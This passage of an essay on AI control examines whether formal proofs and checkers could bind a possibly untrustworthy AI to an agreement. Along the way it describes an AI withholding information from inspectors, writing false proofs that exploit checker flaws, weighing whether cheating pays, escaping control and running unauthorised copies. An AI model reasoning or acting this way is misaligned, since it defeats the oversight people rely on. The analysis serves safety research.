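The AI could affect the last item, the inspectors' knowledge, without touching a proof, a program or a chip. In *AI 2027*, AIs tutor the technical staff, who can no longer keep up with the research. If inspectors learned from an AI how to recognise an altered chip, the AI could leave out the alteration it planned to use. Information from the AI can be safe to use if inspectors can confirm it, for instance by altering a chip themselves and looking at the result, but omissions are dangerous because inspectors can't test for something they have never heard of. Training some inspectors only from books older than the AI would help, but those books wouldn't cover later discoveries.

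Even if all seven held, people would still find it hard to state the agreement's terms formally, to know whether sensor readings are accurate, and to predict what either side will do where no program constrains it.

### The endless chain of verifiers

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI, has argued that verification never reaches firm ground. Applied to the guard, the argument runs:

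1. People believe that the guard is safe because a checker accepted a proof.
2. The checker could be wrong, so they need something to verify it.
3. Whatever verifies the checker could also be wrong, so it needs a verifier too.
4. This never ends, so people can never be certain that the guard is safe.

The conclusion is true. Barendregt's answer is that the last checker should be simple enough for people to understand. This stops the regress in practice, but it leaves the final verification to people, who make mistakes.

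However, the argument doesn't establish how much doubt remains. Each added verifier reduces the doubt, as long as it doesn't fail in the same cases as the others. There is always another verifier to check, but people can stop when the remaining risk is small compared with the other risks in the agreement.

They can also run several checkers side by side and accept a proof only if all of them do. A cheat must then beat every checker with the same file. This is the best reply to Yampolskiy, but it depends on independence. Let q be the chance that the AI can beat any one checker, and c the chance that something lets it beat all of them at once, such as a contradiction in the logic or a mistake in a specification they share. If the checkers are otherwise independent, the chance that the AI can beat all n of them is

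c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

If a strong attacker has q = 50% and c is 2%, one checker leaves a risk of 51%, three leave 14%, and ten leave 2.1%. A hundred more would make almost no difference, because the risk can't fall below c. At that point, writing a second specification or asking for a second proof in a different logic would help more than building another checker.

So Yampolskiy's argument defeats the claim that proofs could guarantee safety, but not the claim that they could make cheating very difficult. Some supporters of formal proof have drawn a similar distinction. The newsletter "Progress in GSAI" (short for "guaranteed safe AI") changed its name to Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods? (2025), partly because "guarantee" doesn't suggest several layers of protection, each with holes.

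Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes a stronger claim, that nobody could prove a safe AI to be safe even if somebody built one. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. It also quotes the view that proving anything significant about an extremely complex system is probably impossible. This may well be true of a large neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves consider language models too messy to verify easily, and want to replace them with ordinary programs that do the same work. But the guard is already an ordinary program, and people can insist on a design that is easy to prove things about. Kang and Kim add that undecidability results rule out a single method for sorting all programs into safe and unsafe ones, but not a proof that a particular program is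 safe.

### Checking old proofs with new checkers

A false proof that passes every checker today may fail the checkers of ten years from now. If people keep the file, they can run each new checker on it, and the AI that wrote the proof can't go back and improve it. To escape detection, that AI would have to write a proof that passed checkers nobody had yet written. A later AI might also find the mistake by studying the file and point to the step that doesn't follow, which people could then confirm for themselves.

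Keeping the proof file conflicts with Yudkowsky's design and with *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, where only the verdict is kept. The proof is discarded because it might contain something that manipulates its readers. A compromise is to store it where only checkers can read it and let each checker output one bit. If a checker rejected the proof, people could decide whether to look at the disputed step.

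Later detection deters an AI only if it expects to lose more from being caught than it could gain by cheating. Let G be what it gains if nobody catches it, L what it loses overall if somebody does, and p the chance that people catch it while they can still do something about it. Cheating is a bad bet for the AI if

p × L > (1 − p) × G

Suppose each year's new checkers have a 30% chance of exposing the false proof. If people can still respond after five years, p, the chance of exposing it in time, is 83%, and a loss one-fifth as large as the gain is enough to deter the AI. If the AI can escape human control within a year, p is only 30%, and the loss must be more than twice the gain. If the first unapproved copy is enough to escape, p is practically zero, and no threatened penalty would deter it.

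Rechecking therefore helps deter small or slow violations, such as running a few more copies than the agreement allows, but it's useless against a single decisive one. People can make rechecking more effective by making permissions temporary. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited time and shutting it down, or moving it to a safe state, unless it passes verification again. If each copy had to pass the latest checkers every month, the AI would gain less from a false proof and people would have more chances to stop it. A list of proofs that never need checking again would have the opposite effect, so people should clear any such list whenever they improve a checker.

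The AI must also have something to lose when the discovery comes. A model that expects people to replace it next year may not care what they find in five years, unless it cares how they treat its successors.

A repaired checker can also reject an honest proof, for instance because the file format has changed. An AI that expected punishment for this would have less reason to be honest, so the agreement could give it time to submit another proof. An AI that proved a true promise about the guard can probably prove it again, but no correct checker for a consistent logic will accept a proof of a false one. The file may also show what the AI intended, because the Lean exploits that AI models helped to find in 2026 mostly needed inputs so contrived that hardly anyone could have written them by accident.

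### Why the AI would need to trust the checker

An agreement would presumably give the AI something too, perhaps the right to start a new copy once it had proved that the copy was safe. The AI would then have reason to worry about a checker that people run. They could alter the checker to reject valid proofs, or falsely report that it had rejected one. They could then refuse to allow the copy, or accuse the AI of cheating and penalise it. If a proof must pass ten checkers, whoever controls any one of them can block it.

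The AI has one advantage over a nuclear inspector facing the same problem. It can find out whether the humans are lying about a verdict without trusting their hardware, because a correct checker gives the same verdict on any machine and the AI can run a published checker itself.

People would want to keep one or two checkers secret so that the AI couldn't search them for flaws, but the AI might reasonably refuse to be bound by a program it had never seen. The two sides could agree that a secret checker may reject a proof only if it identifies a step that breaks the published rules. Anyone could then check whether that step breaks the rules, while learning little about the secret program. If a checker rejected a proof because it ran out of memory, there would be no such step, and people would have to try again on a larger machine.

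The AI might also not want people to see its proof, which could reveal how the new copy works. *Provably safe systems* mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of convincing a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. That would protect the AI's secrets, but with most practical versions, people would have to trust that the AI couldn't break the cryptography. Later checkers would also have less to examine. People who want to be able to recheck the proof in ten years should ask for the full proof, and may have to offer the AI something in return.

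No checker can make people keep their side of the agreement once it has accepted the AI's proof. The AI may be certain that the proof is correct and that every checker has accepted it, and still have to rely on people to start the copy.
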